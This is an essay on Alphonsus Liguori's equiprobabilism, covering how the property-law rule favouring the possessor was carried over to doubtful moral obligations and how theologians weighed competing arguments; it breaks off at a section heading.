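# Alphonsus Liguori's equiprobabilism and the rule that possession favours law or liberty

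## Acting when it is doubtful whether a moral law binds

Equiprobabilism is a method in Catholic moral theology for deciding what to do when it is uncertain whether a moral law binds. The Neapolitan theologian Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787) settled on it about 1762. It is best known for, and named after, the case in which the arguments that the law binds are about as strong as the arguments that it does not. In that case Alphonsus decided by whether the person was free or bound before the doubt arose. If the doubt is whether a law exists at all, the person was free beforehand and stays free. If a law certainly did bind and the doubt is whether it has ended, it still binds. Theologians developed several rival methods of this kind, called "moral systems", from the late sixteenth century onwards.

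A woman recovering from an illness wakes on a day when the Church commands fasting. She knows that illness excuses people from the fast, but doubts whether she is still ill enough. She feels weak but can get up, and two priests whose judgement she trusts have given opposite answers about cases like hers. She cannot postpone the decision, because if she eats breakfast she acts as though the law does not bind her, and if she waits for an answer she spends the day fasting. Aertnys, in *Theologia moralis juxta doctrinam S. Alphonsi Mariae de Ligorio*, an 1886 Latin manual by a member of Alphonsus's order, holds that the morality of an act depends wholly on the state of conscience before and during it. He considers it foolish to start worrying afterwards whether one sinned, but prudent to find out for next time.

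### Safe opinions and probable opinions

The moralists describe her position as a contest between law and liberty. Law here means any rule that would oblige her, whether divine, natural, ecclesiastical or civil. Liberty is her freedom to act where no law obliges. Aertnys compares the two to parties in a lawsuit, since every law restricts liberty, and he treats the rules for doubtful cases as the means of deciding the suit.

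The opinion that the law binds is called the safe opinion because whoever follows it cannot break the law, whichever opinion is true. If the woman fasts and her illness did in fact excuse her, she has gone hungry but done nothing wrong. If she eats and it did not excuse her, she has done what the law forbids, and at best she did so without guilt, which theologians call a material sin. The opinion for liberty is therefore less safe, even if the arguments for it are much stronger.

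A probable opinion is one with reasons or authorities good enough to win the assent of prudent people. The term does not refer to a numerical probability. Two opposite opinions can both be probable, and the more probable one is the one with better support. Bartolomé de Medina, the Spanish Dominican with whom the modern controversy begins, called an opinion probable if it was "held by wise men" and had "first-class arguments" in its favour, in the wording of his entry on New Advent, an online Catholic library.

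That definition is open to abuse, because almost every opinion has had some defender in print. Later writers therefore insisted on solid probability. According to J. M. Harty's 1911 encyclopedia article, now online as Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), an opinion can be solidly probable because of its arguments or the standing of its supporters, but either way it must be able to gain the assent of many prudent men. Probabilists usually held that the authority of five or six theologians notable for learning and prudence was enough, provided that they had reached the opinion independently and that no authoritative decision or unanswered argument had overturned it. Writers who merely collect other people's opinions add nothing. A single theologian of exceptional authority can suffice, and Harty's example is Alphonsus.

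### Why an open doubt is no basis for acting

The moralists unanimously hold that the woman may not act merely on decent odds that she is excused, and the rest of the argument depends on this point.

Aertnys distinguishes speculative doubt from practical doubt. A speculative doubt is about the truth of a matter considered in itself, such as whether painting is a liberal work or a servile one, of the kind the Church forbids on feast days. A practical doubt is about what a particular person may do here and now, such as whether I may paint today. People can live with speculative doubts, but nobody may act in practical doubt, and Aertnys gives two reasons. Anyone who does so willingly exposes himself to a probable danger of sinning. He also shows that he is ready to act whether or not God's law forbids it, and that readiness is already contempt for the law. Aertnys concludes that a person who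 acts in practical doubt commits a sin of the same kind and gravity as the one he suspects. If the woman eats while seriously doubting whether she may, she is guilty of breaking the fast, even if the fast never bound her.

She can always fast. If she cannot get rid of the practical doubt, she must, because the old maxim that in doubt one should choose the safer side then applies to her. Alphonsus gave a pastoral reason for not imposing that maxim in every case, which would make moral systems unnecessary, in the foreword to his own moral theology that Aertnys reprints. He thought that indulgent authors did great harm by lulling sinners, but that rigid authors also ruined souls by presenting counsels of perfection as commands. Some of their hearers came to believe that a harmless act was a mortal sin, did it anyway, and so sinned mortally. Others concluded that salvation on such terms was impossible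 and stopped trying. The first harm to these hearers follows directly from the rule about practical doubt. If acting against a doubtful conscience is itself a sin, a teacher who adds doubtful obligations leads people to commit more sins.

The woman needs only a modest degree of certainty. Following Thomas Aquinas, Aertnys holds that human actions, which deal with changeable particulars, do not admit of proof. He requires only what he calls moral certainty in the broad sense, meaning a judgement that leaves no prudent doubt, though it may leave some reasonable fear of being wrong.

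### How a reflex principle closes the question

A person who doubts whether a moral law binds her must first try to find out. Her effort must match the seriousness of the matter, but Aertnys asks only for what sensible people do in important business. A learned person consults books and more learned colleagues. Someone without training asks a parish priest, a confessor or another devout and learned adviser, and acts on the advice.

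Sometimes the inquiry settles the matter directly, with reasons that bear on the disputed point itself. Aertnys's example is writing on a feast day. The Church forbids servile work on feast days, writing is not servile work, and therefore I may write. But often the inquiry ends with good arguments on both sides, and a person then needs a reflex principle. This is a general rule about doubt that makes certain what a person may do, without showing which opinion is true. Aertnys's model is the criminal court. The judge cannot tell from the evidence whether the accused is guilty, and studying it further will not help. He is nevertheless certain that he should acquit, because no one should condemn a person in doubt. In the same way, on Aertnys's view, a soldier may be unable to tell whether a war is just and still be certain that he may lawfully fight in it at his prince's command.

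The speculative question of whether the law binds stays open, but a person can use a reflex principle to determine with certainty what they may do while it is open. Their practical judgement rests on this answer, so they act with a certain conscience. The most common reflex principle in the literature is that a doubtful law does not bind. Alphonsus's method also relies on the possession rule, a maxim from property law that gives the party already in possession the stronger position when there is doubt.

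This works only if the reflex principle is itself certain, since otherwise the person has traded one doubt for another. But theologians disagree about which reflex principles hold and how far they reach. Opponents of probabilism, the most permissive of the systems that survived, argued that a system so many theologians reject cannot be certain, and so cannot make anyone certain. According to Harty at Catholic Answers, defenders replied that a system is of use only to those who are convinced of it, and that they can be convinced even though others disagree. That seems a fair answer for a theologian who has worked through the arguments. It is less help to the woman with her breakfast, who has not done so, and whose certainty in practice comes from her confessor.

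### Doubts of law and doubts of fact

A doubt of law concerns a precept or an obligation, such as whether the Church commands something or whether the command extends to people in one's position. A doubt of fact concerns whether something happened. Aertnys gives as examples whether someone made a vow, whether a priest has already recited his required daily prayers, and whether a person consented to a temptation. Obligations depend on facts, so a doubt of fact usually leads to a doubt of law. A man who cannot remember whether he made a vow, for example, does not know whether one binds him. In Aertnys's scheme, rules about doubtful facts show whether law or liberty has possession, and the doubt about the obligation can then be resolved on that basis.

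Harty gives the example of a man eating meat late on Thursday night who does not know whether midnight has passed. Catholic law forbade meat on Fridays. The man doubts only the hour, not the law, but he therefore doubts whether he may lawfully go on eating. Probabilists allowed him to rely on a solidly probable opinion about the time. But they did not allow a priest, on the same occasion, to eat meat because Friday was probably over and to put off the day's last prayers because Friday was probably not yet over, since he would then be certain to break one obligation or the other.

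These methods do not apply to some doubts, because more than lawfulness is at stake. A priest who is unsure whether he is using valid matter for a sacrament may not rely on a probable opinion, except in necessity, because acting in good conscience does not make an invalid sacrament valid. Another person's established rights also limit their use. Someone who certainly owed money and is unsure whether he paid it back must, on the prevailing view, pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt.

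### Five answers to the same question

When it is doubtful whether a law binds, the moral systems differ over how strong the opinion for liberty must be before a person may act on it. Tutiorists held that one must follow the safe opinion unless the opinion for liberty is certain or, in milder versions, nearly certain. Probabiliorists let a person act against the safe opinion only when the opinion for liberty is more probable. Equiprobabilists accept equal or nearly equal probability if the doubt is whether a law exists, but require the opinion for liberty to be more probable if the doubt is whether a law has ended. Probabilists let a person act on any solidly probable opinion for liberty, even when the safe opinion is more probable. Laxists accepted an opinion for liberty that was only slightly probable.

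Medina gave probabilism its classic formula in his commentary on Aquinas, published at Salamanca in 1577: "if an opinion is probable it is lawful to follow it", even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Within a generation or two most Catholic theologians had accepted this view. Popes later ruled out both extremes. Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679, and in 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the thesis that one may not follow even the most probable opinion for liberty. After that, the dispute was mainly among the three systems in the middle, though a moderate tutiorism lingered.

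The five systems compare the backing for two opinions and ignore whether the law is grave or trivial and whether breaking it would do anybody any good. A later system, compensationism, considered both and required that breaking the law bring a benefit in proportion to the law's importance and the likelihood that it binds. In 1911 Harty judged that compensationism had won little support.

### Alphonsus and his three propositions

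Alphonsus was a lawyer before he was a priest. He left the Naples courts, founded the Congregation of the Most Holy Redeemer (the Redemptorists) in 1732 to preach to neglected people, and became bishop of Sant'Agata de' Goti in 1762. His main work, the *Theologia moralis*, first appeared in 1748 and went through many revisions. Raphael Gallagher has translated its first treatise, on conscience, into English for Redemptorist Communications. Alphonsus had held two of the other systems before adopting equiprobabilism. In 1871 Pius IX declared him a Doctor of the Church, a title for saints whose teaching has special authority.

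His followers put the mature position in three propositions:

1. When the opinion for the law is notably and certainly more probable, the person must follow it.
2. When the two opinions are equally or almost equally probable and the doubt is whether a law exists, the person may follow the opinion for liberty.
3. When the two opinions are equally or almost equally probable and the doubt is whether a law has ended, the person must go on observing the law.

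Connell, in *Equiprobabilism*, adds the converse of the first, that a person may follow the opinion for liberty in either kind of doubt if it is notably more probable. The threefold wording comes from later manuals. According to Harty at Catholic Answers, the dissertation in which Alphonsus announced his new view contained two propositions, one on equally probable opinions and one on cases where the opinion for the law is notably more probable. But the distinction between a law that may never have existed and a law that may have ended is not a later addition, since Aertnys cites a numbered paragraph of the *Theologia moralis* for it.

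The convalescent's case comes under the third proposition. There is certainly a fast today, and she doubts only whether her illness excuses her from it. If the arguments are balanced, she must fast unless she obtains a dispensation, and Aertnys gives the same ruling on this kind of doubt. If she had instead doubted whether the Church commanded a fast today, the same balance of arguments would have left her free to eat.

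## The possession rule in property law and in conscience

Alphonsus relied on the possession rule in evenly balanced doubts. Moralists quote it as *in dubio melior est conditio possidentis* (in doubt, the possessor is in the better position). Its source in church law is the *Liber Sextus*, a collection that Pope Boniface VIII promulgated in 1298, which ends with eighty-eight short rules of law. Two of these bear on possession, and Peters (2022) translates them in *The Rules of Canon Law by Vittorio Bartoccetti*. Under rule 11, when the parties' rights are unclear, a judge should favour the defendant over the accuser. Under rule 65, when the two sides are equally at fault or have equally good cases, the possessor is in the stronger position.

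Scholars generally credit the jurist Dinus of Mugello with compiling the eighty-eight rules, many of which have Roman models. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rules of Law (Regulae Iuris)*, Boniface followed the example of the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century anthology of Roman jurists, which closes with a title of 211 such maxims. In that title, the jurist Paul prefers the possessor where the cases are equal, and Gaius treats defendants more favourably than plaintiffs. Justinian's textbook for law students, the *Institutes* of 533, has the fullest explanation. A possessor keeps a thing, even if it is not his, unless the claimant can prove ownership, so a judge normally decides against the claimant when both sides' rights are obscure.

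Canonists disagree about the standing of Boniface's rules. Catholic Answers' *Liber Sextus Decretalium* treats them as real church laws because they belong to a collection the pope approved, but notes that the canonist Laurin took the opposite view. *Rules of Law* presents them as tools of interpretation, which a lawyer must apply together with similar laws, general principles and equity. On either account they are rules for judging legal cases, and a theologian who applies one to matters of conscience has to give a further reason.

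### What possession does in a lawsuit

A farmer holds a field, and her neighbour sues her for it, claiming that his grandfather lent it to her family. She says her family bought it. The deed is lost, and the old people in the village contradict each other. The neighbour wins if he can prove the loan, even though the farmer possesses the field. Otherwise, she keeps it without having to prove the sale. Possession therefore determines who has to produce the proof, and who loses if nobody can. If the farmer keeps the field, the judge has found only that her neighbour failed to prove his claim, not that she owns it.

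A judge might reasonably count long possession as evidence of ownership, since people who hold land usually own it. Rule 65 applies only after he has weighed all the evidence, including possession, and found the two cases equal. It then favours the possessor, even if possession is no sign of ownership. A moralist who borrows the rule can use it to decide what to do when the arguments for and against a law's existence are equally strong, but it gives him no new argument about whether the law exists.

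The burden of proof can also change sides within a single case. Vittorio Bartoccetti, the twentieth-century Roman canonist whose commentary Peters translates, gives the example of a creditor who sues for a debt. The creditor must first prove that the debt exists. If the debtor then replies that he has already paid, he becomes the claimant on that point, because he is asserting a change to an established debt. He must prove the payment, and if he has no evidence the judge will rule against him. Alphonsus reasons similarly about a law that certainly bound but may have ended.

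### Good faith, equal claims and doubtful possession

According to the philosopher Rudolf Schüßler, who traces the rule's history in a chapter of Mäkinen and Korkman (2006), *Transformations in Medieval and Early-Modern Rights Discourse*, a possessor can use the rule only if she is in good faith and the competing claims are equal. Good faith means that she believes the thing is rightfully hers, or at least has no uncontroversial reason to think that someone else has a valid claim. The claims are equal if the nature of the case does not already favour one side.

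Lawyers and theologians disputed how long good faith had to last. Suppose a man learns that his father acquired the family's land by fraud, but the time limit for legal action has passed. Civil lawyers let him keep the land, since they required good faith only while somebody could still sue. Some canonists and theologians replied that nobody can in good conscience keep what he knows was wrongfully acquired. Courts generally followed the civil lawyers, who thought the stricter view impractical.

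It is harder to say whether a possessor who merely doubts his title is still in good faith. The fifteenth-century canonist Nicolaus de Tudeschis, known as Panormitanus, held that in doubt one should presume good faith. But that rule is for judging another person, and a possessor can examine his own mind without presuming. The Salamanca theologian Mancio de Corpus Christi (d. 1576) discussed at length whether doubt deprives a possessor of the good faith he needs to become owner by lapse of time, as Hallebeek (2018) shows in *Fides integra, sana, non vaccilans*.

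These conditions mattered in the sixteenth century, when Juan de Guevara, a professor at Salamanca, applied the rule to Charles V's doubts about his right to the Americas. Guevara argued that if the reasons on each side are equal, a prince who took possession in good faith may keep everything he possesses. Bartolomé de Las Casas, the best-known defender of the Indians, attacked the premise of good faith, without which Guevara's conclusion fails even if the rule is valid. He argued that, whatever the Spanish crown knew at the beginning, the conquistadors must have known that their own conduct destroyed any presumption of good faith. Schüßler thinks that modern readers will find this argument sound, but it persuaded few Spanish lawyers.

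Rule 65 cannot be applied when possession itself is doubtful. If both families have grazed animals on the field for as long as anyone remembers, the judge cannot tell which of them to favour as possessor. Rule 11 may still help him, because he always knows who brought the suit. A doubt of conscience involves no suit, so moralists looked instead for a presumption that would show whether law or liberty had possession first. The Jesuit Beati devoted a question in *Qvæstiones Morales Selectiores De Lege Interna Et Externa* to whether a doubtful conscience can guide action when possession is doubtful. If no presumption is available and no other reflex principle fits, the person is still in practical doubt and must take the safer side.

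### How theologians moved the rule to conscience

Medieval canonists kept the possession rule and the safer-side rule apart. In a public court, the possessor had the advantage. In what theologians called the court of conscience, where a person and her confessor judged her acts, anyone in doubt had to choose the safer side. Doubt meant a roughly even balance of reasons, the same situation that rule 65 covers in public court. The same evidence could therefore lead to opposite answers in the two courts. Schüßler found no medieval author who used possession to override the safer-side rule, except possibly in some marriage problems.

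The change began with a dispute about obedience and marriage. In the late fifteenth century Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, applied the safer-side rule strictly to soldiers who doubted whether a war was just and to spouses who doubted whether their marriage was valid. Domingo de Soto, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, answered him with the possession rule. He argued that a king possesses his soldiers' obedience and can expect it while the doubt lasts. He compared the king to a husband or wife, who could claim sexual intercourse even when the marriage's validity was in doubt. Here the rule worked against personal freedom, because the soldier had to fight and the doubting spouse had to comply if another person already held a claim over them.

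Soto then used the possession rule in favour of freedom. In his treatise *De iustitia et iure*, he considered a very young boy who had vowed to become a monk. The law presumed that a boy below the age of puberty lacked the use of reason, so anyone who wanted to hold him to the vow had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could understand what he was promising. Until then the boy remained free, which Soto equated with remaining in his own possession. Soto may have meant only that a religious order could not claim the boy, much as a master might fail to prove ownership of a servant. Or, because a vow is a promise to God, he may have meant that a person holds his liberty even against God. Schüßler is cautious about the latter reading, since Soto's concern seems to be the practical difficulty of judging a teenager's maturity.

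Other theologians gradually extended the rule. Medina, who gave probabilism its formula, let people invoke possession against a doubtful demand for obedience that would burden them heavily. The canonist Martín de Azpilcueta wrote that the possessor's position is better in doubts, "above all" in matters of justice, which implies that the rule has some use elsewhere. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez went further in lectures of 1581–82. He held that a law does not oblige someone who doubts whether it exists, because the possessor is in the better position and a person retains his liberty. He did not yet apply the rule to every kind of moral doubt.

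His fellow Jesuit Gabriel Vázquez objected that the rule holds only in matters of justice, where people have rival claims to goods. He criticised Soto for applying it to vows, and added that anyone who did so would have to apply it to every moral doubt. Vázquez meant this as a warning, but many later casuists, the theologians who specialised in cases of conscience, accepted the conclusion.

Tomás Sánchez, a Jesuit in Granada, applied the possession rule to conscience in *De matrimonio*, his 1602 treatise on marriage. He holds that a man who still doubts, after sufficient inquiry, whether he promised to marry is not bound, and that the same is true of someone who doubts whether he made a vow. He reasons that the possessor's position is better "not only in matters of justice but everywhere else", and that the will possesses its freedom. In his *Opus morale* he also carried over the burden of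 proof, placing it on whoever wants to impose an obligation, so that law and liberty were treated like the two parties to a property suit. Juan de Salas, who taught at the Jesuits' Collegio Romano in Rome, developed the theory further in a commentary on Aquinas published in 1607–09. He held that the possessor of his own freedom is in the better position, just as the possessor of an external thing is.

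Rule 65 concerns equal cases, but Salas used possession to defend following an opinion for liberty even when the opinion for the law was more probable. Probabilists preferred the wording "in doubt", which made this easier because it can cover more than "in an equal case". Alphonsus kept closer to the legal text by confining the rule to opinions of equal or nearly equal weight. He would have known the extended version well, since he published the first edition of his own moral theology as notes on Hermann Busenbaum's handbook for confessors, a seventeenth-century best-seller that copied Sánchez almost word for word on this point.

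Jesuits had their own reasons for emphasising liberty. Decock's *Jesuit freedom of contract* (2009) describes how they drew on the shared tradition of Roman and canon law for a method that could free people from unduly burdensome obligations in conscience. Schüßler adds that Sánchez and Salas wrote during the fiercest years of a quarrel with the Dominicans over grace, in which the Jesuits were defending the freedom of the will. The rule's use outside matters of justice remained disputed. In *Theologia Scholastica* (1695), a work from the Benedictine university of Salzburg, Mezger still asked whether the possessor's position is better outside such matters, and answered that it is. In *Ethica Amoris* (1709), Henricus de Sancto Ignatio attacked the claim that liberty has possession as a novel doctrine to which the legal rule does not extend.

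### Law and liberty as litigants

The *Institutes* define liberty as the natural ability to do what one pleases unless force or law prevents it (*Imperatoris Iustiniani Institutiones*, Documenta Catholica Omnia). On that definition, people have liberty wherever no law has intervened. To call liberty the possessor is then to claim that the person was free in this matter until a law restricted her.

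The comparison with land is weakest on how to establish possession. A judge can establish that a farmer possesses a field, because people can see her ploughing it, before he considers whether she owns it. Moral liberty can't be seen in this way, and whether a person is free now depends on whether the law binds her, which is the question in dispute. The theologians therefore had to find possession in the past, at a time when she was certainly free or certainly bound. This is easy for most church laws, because they have a date, but critics denied that there was any such time for God's eternal law. The Dominican Daniele Concina also called liberty's right of possession imaginary and an injury to God's mastery over human beings.

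The result also depends on who counts as the possessor, which the rule does not specify. Moralists used the rule to reassure buyers in the African slave trade who doubted whether the captors had enslaved a person lawfully. They held that a buyer in good faith was the possessor and could keep or resell the captive with a good conscience. If the captive is instead counted as the possessor of himself, as Soto counted the boy who had made a vow, the same rule sets him free.

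In court, a claimant argues his own side before a judge who has nothing to gain from either verdict. In conscience, the person who wants her liberty also weighs the arguments against it and decides. Sánchez puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose an obligation, but the legislator is not there to meet it, so if she does not look for the arguments on the law's side, nobody else will. Sánchez's condition of sufficient inquiry therefore serves much of the purpose that good faith serves in a suit over land, and a confessor provides some of a judge's independence.

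Another difference supports Vázquez's restriction to matters of justice. Whatever the judge decides about the field, one of two people may lose what is rightfully theirs, so he has no safe option. The woman who doubts whether she must fast has one, because she wrongs nobody by going without breakfast. Salas would reply that she still loses something, because her liberty is a good that she possesses, together with the right to do what is useful to her. The two cases are then comparable only to someone who already regards an unnecessary obligation as a real loss. Alphonsus did, since he had seen rigid teaching drive people to despair.

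### Why a rule for courts should bind in conscience

Even if the comparison holds, someone may object that Boniface's rules were written for outward courts. Equiprobabilists themselves raised this objection against probabilists, who cited several of the rules, including rule 30, under which one should follow the minimum in obscure matters, and argued that God is not a stricter legislator than his Church. According to Harty's encyclopedia article, equiprobabilists replied that many of these rules directly concern the external forum, the Church's public courts, and that one should not transfer them to conscience without due limitation. But their own system depends on transferring the possession rule, rule 65, so they need a reason for admitting it that does not also admit the rest.

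The rule already applied in conscience to property, which partly answers the objection that it belongs only to outward courts. A farmer who wins her case under rule 65 still has to ask whether she may keep the field. If the rule only restrained the judge, she would have to treat her doubt as a reason to hand over the field, or at least share it, as soon as she left the court. Vázquez accepted the rule in matters of justice, though he opposed its wider use. The objection therefore has little force where land is concerned, but more force against extending the rule from land to liberty.

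That step depends on why the rule is right. If judges favour possessors because lawsuits must end and people need to know who may plough which field, the reason concerns public order and doesn't guide a private conscience. If they do so because it is unfair to take something from a person without proof, the reason applies to anyone who would impose a burden, including a confessor. Aertnys takes the second view in his comparison with the judge who must acquit in doubt, since he regards a conviction on uncertain evidence as a wrong to the accused and not merely as bad procedure. The second view explains rule 65 more plausibly, but it proves less than Salas wanted, because a claimant with the notably stronger case has offered some proof.

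Equiprobabilists also accept rule 65 and reject rule 30 out of fairness to possessors. Rule 65 protects whichever side was in possession, so it can favour a law as well as a person, as it did when Soto applied it to soldiers. Rule 30 always favours the lighter burden. If it applied in conscience without limitation, the convalescent could eat, arguing that her duty to fast had become obscure.

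## When the arguments for law and liberty count as equal

Rule 65 helps a possessor only when the two sides have equally good cases. A person in doubt must therefore weigh the arguments before she asks whether law or liberty has possession. If one side is clearly stronger, she does not need the possession rule. Alphonsus covers a clear advantage for the law in the first of his three propositions, which holds that a notably and certainly more probable opinion for the law binds. According to Harty's article at Catholic Answers, he stated it in the dissertation of 1762 and again in the sixth edition of the *Theologia moralis* in 1767. In another manual, the *Homo apostolicus*, quoted by Aertnys, he wrote that almost all writers of the previous century had let people follow the less probable opinion in such a case, and he called their view lax.

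### Equal and nearly equal

Doubt in the strict sense is a suspension of judgement. Aertnys compares the doubter's mind to a pair of scales with equal weights in the pans, or to a stone that two equal forces pull in opposite directions. Someone with an opinion has accepted one side, though with some fear of being wrong. If neither side has a serious reason, it is prudent to dismiss the doubt as a scruple. If both have serious reasons of about the same weight, the doubter cannot settle the matter by choosing the side she likes, because the choice would come from her will alone. Aertnys calls such a choice rash.

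Exact equality must be rare, and Alphonsus also counts opinions as balanced when one is only slightly more probable. Aertnys justifies this with two maxims, that a little counts as nothing and that a small excess is deceptive.

The second maxim is that the human mind, which he thinks sin has clouded, is not sharp enough to detect a slight preponderance without fear of error. Alphonsus had made a similar point about theologians in an earlier dissertation. He was sure that a Franciscan who defended Duns Scotus would have opposed Scotus with all his strength if he had joined the Dominicans instead, and that people often find an opinion more probable because it belongs to their own school. He thought the learned were more prone to this than the unlearned, since they can more easily find reasons for what they already want to believe.

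The first maxim concerns what it takes to win assent. Most of the weight on the heavier side offsets the weight on the lighter side, so the excess must justify assent. A prudent person accepts a conclusion only for a serious reason, so the excess must be a serious reason by itself. Alphonsus wrote in a letter that an opinion need be only one degree more probable, and Aertnys takes him to mean a degree large enough to make an opinion probable by itself.

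Aertnys concludes that certain and notable excess always go together, because nobody can be certain of a small difference. That seems too strong. A confessor might find equally good arguments and five equally good authors on each side, then discover a sixth author for the law. He can be certain that the law's side has gained slightly. The weakness of human judgement gives him no reason to ignore the gain, but he may still ignore it because one more author would not by himself win a prudent person's assent.

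### Weighing reasons and counting authors

Aertnys holds that only reasons make an opinion probable, so its extrinsic probability, which comes from its supporters, depends on its intrinsic probability, which comes from its reasons. An author's support matters because readers may presume that he examined the question and had good reasons for his answer. A few authors who treat a question at length outweigh many who mention it in passing. One author can even make an opinion more probable than the common one if he is learned, impartial and not fond of novelty, has a sound reason that the others overlooked, and can answer their arguments.

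Alphonsus thought that the seventeenth-century casuists Caramuel, Diana and Tamburini were learned and honest but had been incautious and too lenient in several opinions, so readers could not rely on them as they could on Suárez, Soto, Sánchez or Vázquez. He placed Aquinas, Bonaventure, Antoninus and Scotus above all of these. He wrote that he had taken great care to put reason before authority when choosing between opinions. Aertnys accordingly holds that a learned theologian who finds a convincing reason for one side, and no adequate answer to it, may not go on treating the other side as probable because respected authors support it. But if he suspects that those authors could answer him, he should not condemn their view at once.

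According to Harty's article at Catholic Answers, probabilists used the rules about authority to argue against equiprobabilism itself. They said that probabilism is the more probable system because most theologians favour it, so equiprobabilists, who let people follow the more probable opinion, ought to accept it in practice. Equiprobabilists replied that authority is worthless once someone has refuted the arguments behind it, and that greater probability does not give the certainty a reflex principle needs. The second reply is in tension with their own rule, which treats a notably greater probability as certain enough to oblige. The two are consistent only if the probabilist majority does not make probabilism notably more probable, so the equiprobabilists' case rests mainly on the first reply.

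### A painter on a feast day

A painter wants to finish a picture on a feast day but does not know whether painting is servile work. She doubts whether the law covers this kind of work at all, so liberty has possession. Numbers can help illustrate the weighing, though they are a modern aid. They represent the weight of the arguments after careful inquiry, not the probability that the law binds her.

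A woman who doubts whether a law forbids her to paint may do so if the arguments weigh 50 for the law and 50 for liberty. If they weigh 55 for the law and 45 for liberty, she may still paint, because an excess of 10 is too small to persuade a prudent person, and the possession rule applies as though the sides were equal. If they weigh 75 for the law and 25 for liberty, she may not paint, because the excess is 50 and her freedom before the doubt arose no longer helps her.

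The letter's test shows roughly where the margin ends. Suppose an opinion with nothing against it needs a weight of at least 20 to be probable. The excess reaches 20 at 60 to 40, and beyond that point the opinion for the law binds. The 25 for liberty in the last case is more than 20, so the opinion that she may paint would be probable if she considered it alone. A probabilist who accepts these weights will let her paint, while an equiprobabilist will not. Someone who sets the minimum at 30 moves the line to 65 to 35. Neither minimum has any authority, and two careful confessors could place the same case on opposite sides of the line.

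### Why a notably more probable law binds

The main argument is that a law is no longer doubtful in the strict sense when the reasons for it are much stronger. The possession rule and the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind are both meant to help a person who has suspended judgement. Aertnys argues that in this case she has no cause to suspend it, and should accept that the law binds even if she keeps some fear of being wrong. He adds that possession is easier to overcome in conscience than in court. Justice is the strictest of the virtues, so a lawsuit over property requires stricter proof, whereas moral proof is enough to settle whether an act is lawful.

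Alphonsus wrote in some places that a law must be certain and manifest to oblige, and in others that the opinion in its favour need only be notably more probable. Aertnys reconciles the two by taking certainty in the broad sense, which is all that he requires for any action. On this reading, a law is certain in the only way that practical matters usually permit when the opinion in its favour is notably more probable.

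Equiprobabilists found support in Suárez, whom most people regard as a typical probabilist. Harty at Catholic Answers quotes his treatise on laws as saying that greater probability is a kind of moral certainty if the excess of probability is certain. This condition requires a person to be certain that the arguments for the law are better, which is less than being certain that the law applies. Someone can be quite sure that one explanation of an event has more evidence than another and still not know which is correct. Suárez wrote only of "a kind of" certainty, and his remark helps equiprobabilists only if being certain which side has the better arguments is enough to settle what a person must do.

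Alphonsus's other reason was the duty to love truth, for which Aertnys quotes the prophet Zechariah. When people cannot establish the truth, they should at least follow the opinion that seems nearer to it. Someone who chooses a less probable opinion over an evidently more probable one can hardly claim to be looking for the truth, and Aertnys thinks that only her liking for liberty can explain the choice. An opponent can object to the word "nearer", because painting on a feast day is either forbidden or not, and if it is not, the opinion that it is forbidden is false however well supported it is. An equiprobabilist can reply that people can follow the truth only through the evidence for it.

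Aertnys also argues that probabilists already accept the rule without realizing it. They all refuse to act on an opinion whose probability is itself doubtful. In his scheme, the opposite of such an opinion is notably more probable, so in rejecting the first they have accepted the second. But this assumes that a notable excess on one side always makes the probability of the other side doubtful, which probabilists deny. Aertnys further cites rule 45 of Boniface's collection, under which people should look to what is more likely in obscure matters. Probabilists could reply, as equiprobabilists replied to them about rule 30, that a rule for the Church's courts does not apply without limitation in matters of conscience.

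In 1680 the Holy Office, the Roman department responsible for doctrine, issued a decree in favour of Thyrsus González, a Jesuit professor at Salamanca and later head of his order, who had written against probabilism. Innocent XI praised him and ordered the Jesuit general to let members of the order attack the view that one may follow a less probable opinion, "known and estimated as such", against a more probable one. Equiprobabilists cited the decree as evidence of what the pope thought of that view. Harty's article at Catholic Answers gives the probabilists' reply that the pope opposed their system but ordered only that Jesuits be free to teach the other side. Probabilists also pointed out that González was a strict probabiliorist, whom Alphonsus himself considered an extremist. The decree is good evidence that Innocent disliked probabilism, but it doesn't help with cases where the opposing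 opinions are nearly equal in probability, which is where Alphonsus and González differ.

### Whether a stronger argument destroys a weaker one

Equiprobabilists often said that in the painter's last case the opinion for liberty is no longer probable. Aertnys quotes a proof of this from a logic textbook by Storchenau. In the proof, part of the greater probability equals the lesser one and offsets it, which leaves the question in doubt. The rest then pushes the weaker opinion below doubt, and anything below doubt is improbable. In the painter's case, 25 of the law's 75 would leave the matter in doubt, and the other 50 would make the opinion for liberty improbable.

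The proof also works at 55 to 45, where a remainder of 10 would put the weaker opinion below doubt. If it is sound, any excess in favour of the law makes the law binding, which is probabiliorism. Probabiliorists argued that stronger reasons annul weaker ones, and Harty at Catholic Answers lists this among their principal arguments. Alphonsus's followers can use the proof only if they first justify the claim that a slight excess counts as nothing.

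Probabilists denied that the weaker opinion disappears. According to Harty, they argued that when the two opinions rest on different grounds, the arguments do not weaken one another. Even when both rest on the same argument, they held, the weaker opinion keeps some probability as long as the stronger one falls short of certainty. As an example of different grounds, the painter may have a strong argument that painting is manual labour like other crafts, and a weaker one that it is work of the mind like writing. The first does not weaken the second, because proving that she uses her hands does not show that she isn't using her mind.

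Aertnys holds that if two trustworthy witnesses say something happened and two equally trustworthy witnesses deny it, their testimony cancels out. But he admits that such direct contradiction is rare in moral controversies, where the reasons on each side are usually of different kinds. When such reasons are equally strong, both opinions remain probable, but we cannot assent to either. If an argument stays probable against an equally strong argument of a different kind, it is hard to see why it should lose its probability when the opposing argument becomes stronger, since the first argument has not changed.

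He can avoid the difficulty by separating two senses of probable. An opinion is probable in itself if its reasons are serious when taken alone, and comparatively probable if they remain serious beside the reasons on the other side. Aertnys allows that a much weaker opinion may still be probable in itself, but he requires comparative probability for action. He cites Suárez and many other authors for the view that a person must compare both sides before calling an opinion probable. Alphonsus required the reasons and authorities for liberty to be equal, or nearly equal, to those for the law.

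The probabilists seem right that a weaker argument can remain a good one. Admitting this weakens the equiprobabilist position less than equiprobabilists' talk of destroyed opinions suggests. They need only show that a prudent person who has compared the arguments could not accept the weaker conclusion and ought to accept the stronger. When the balance is 75 to 25, most people would agree that she could not accept the weaker conclusion. It is less clear that she ought to accept the stronger, because she might reasonably accept neither. If she suspends judgement, the law is still doubtful to her, and the probabilist will say that it does not bind.

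### Whether the duty to seek truth leads back to the safe side

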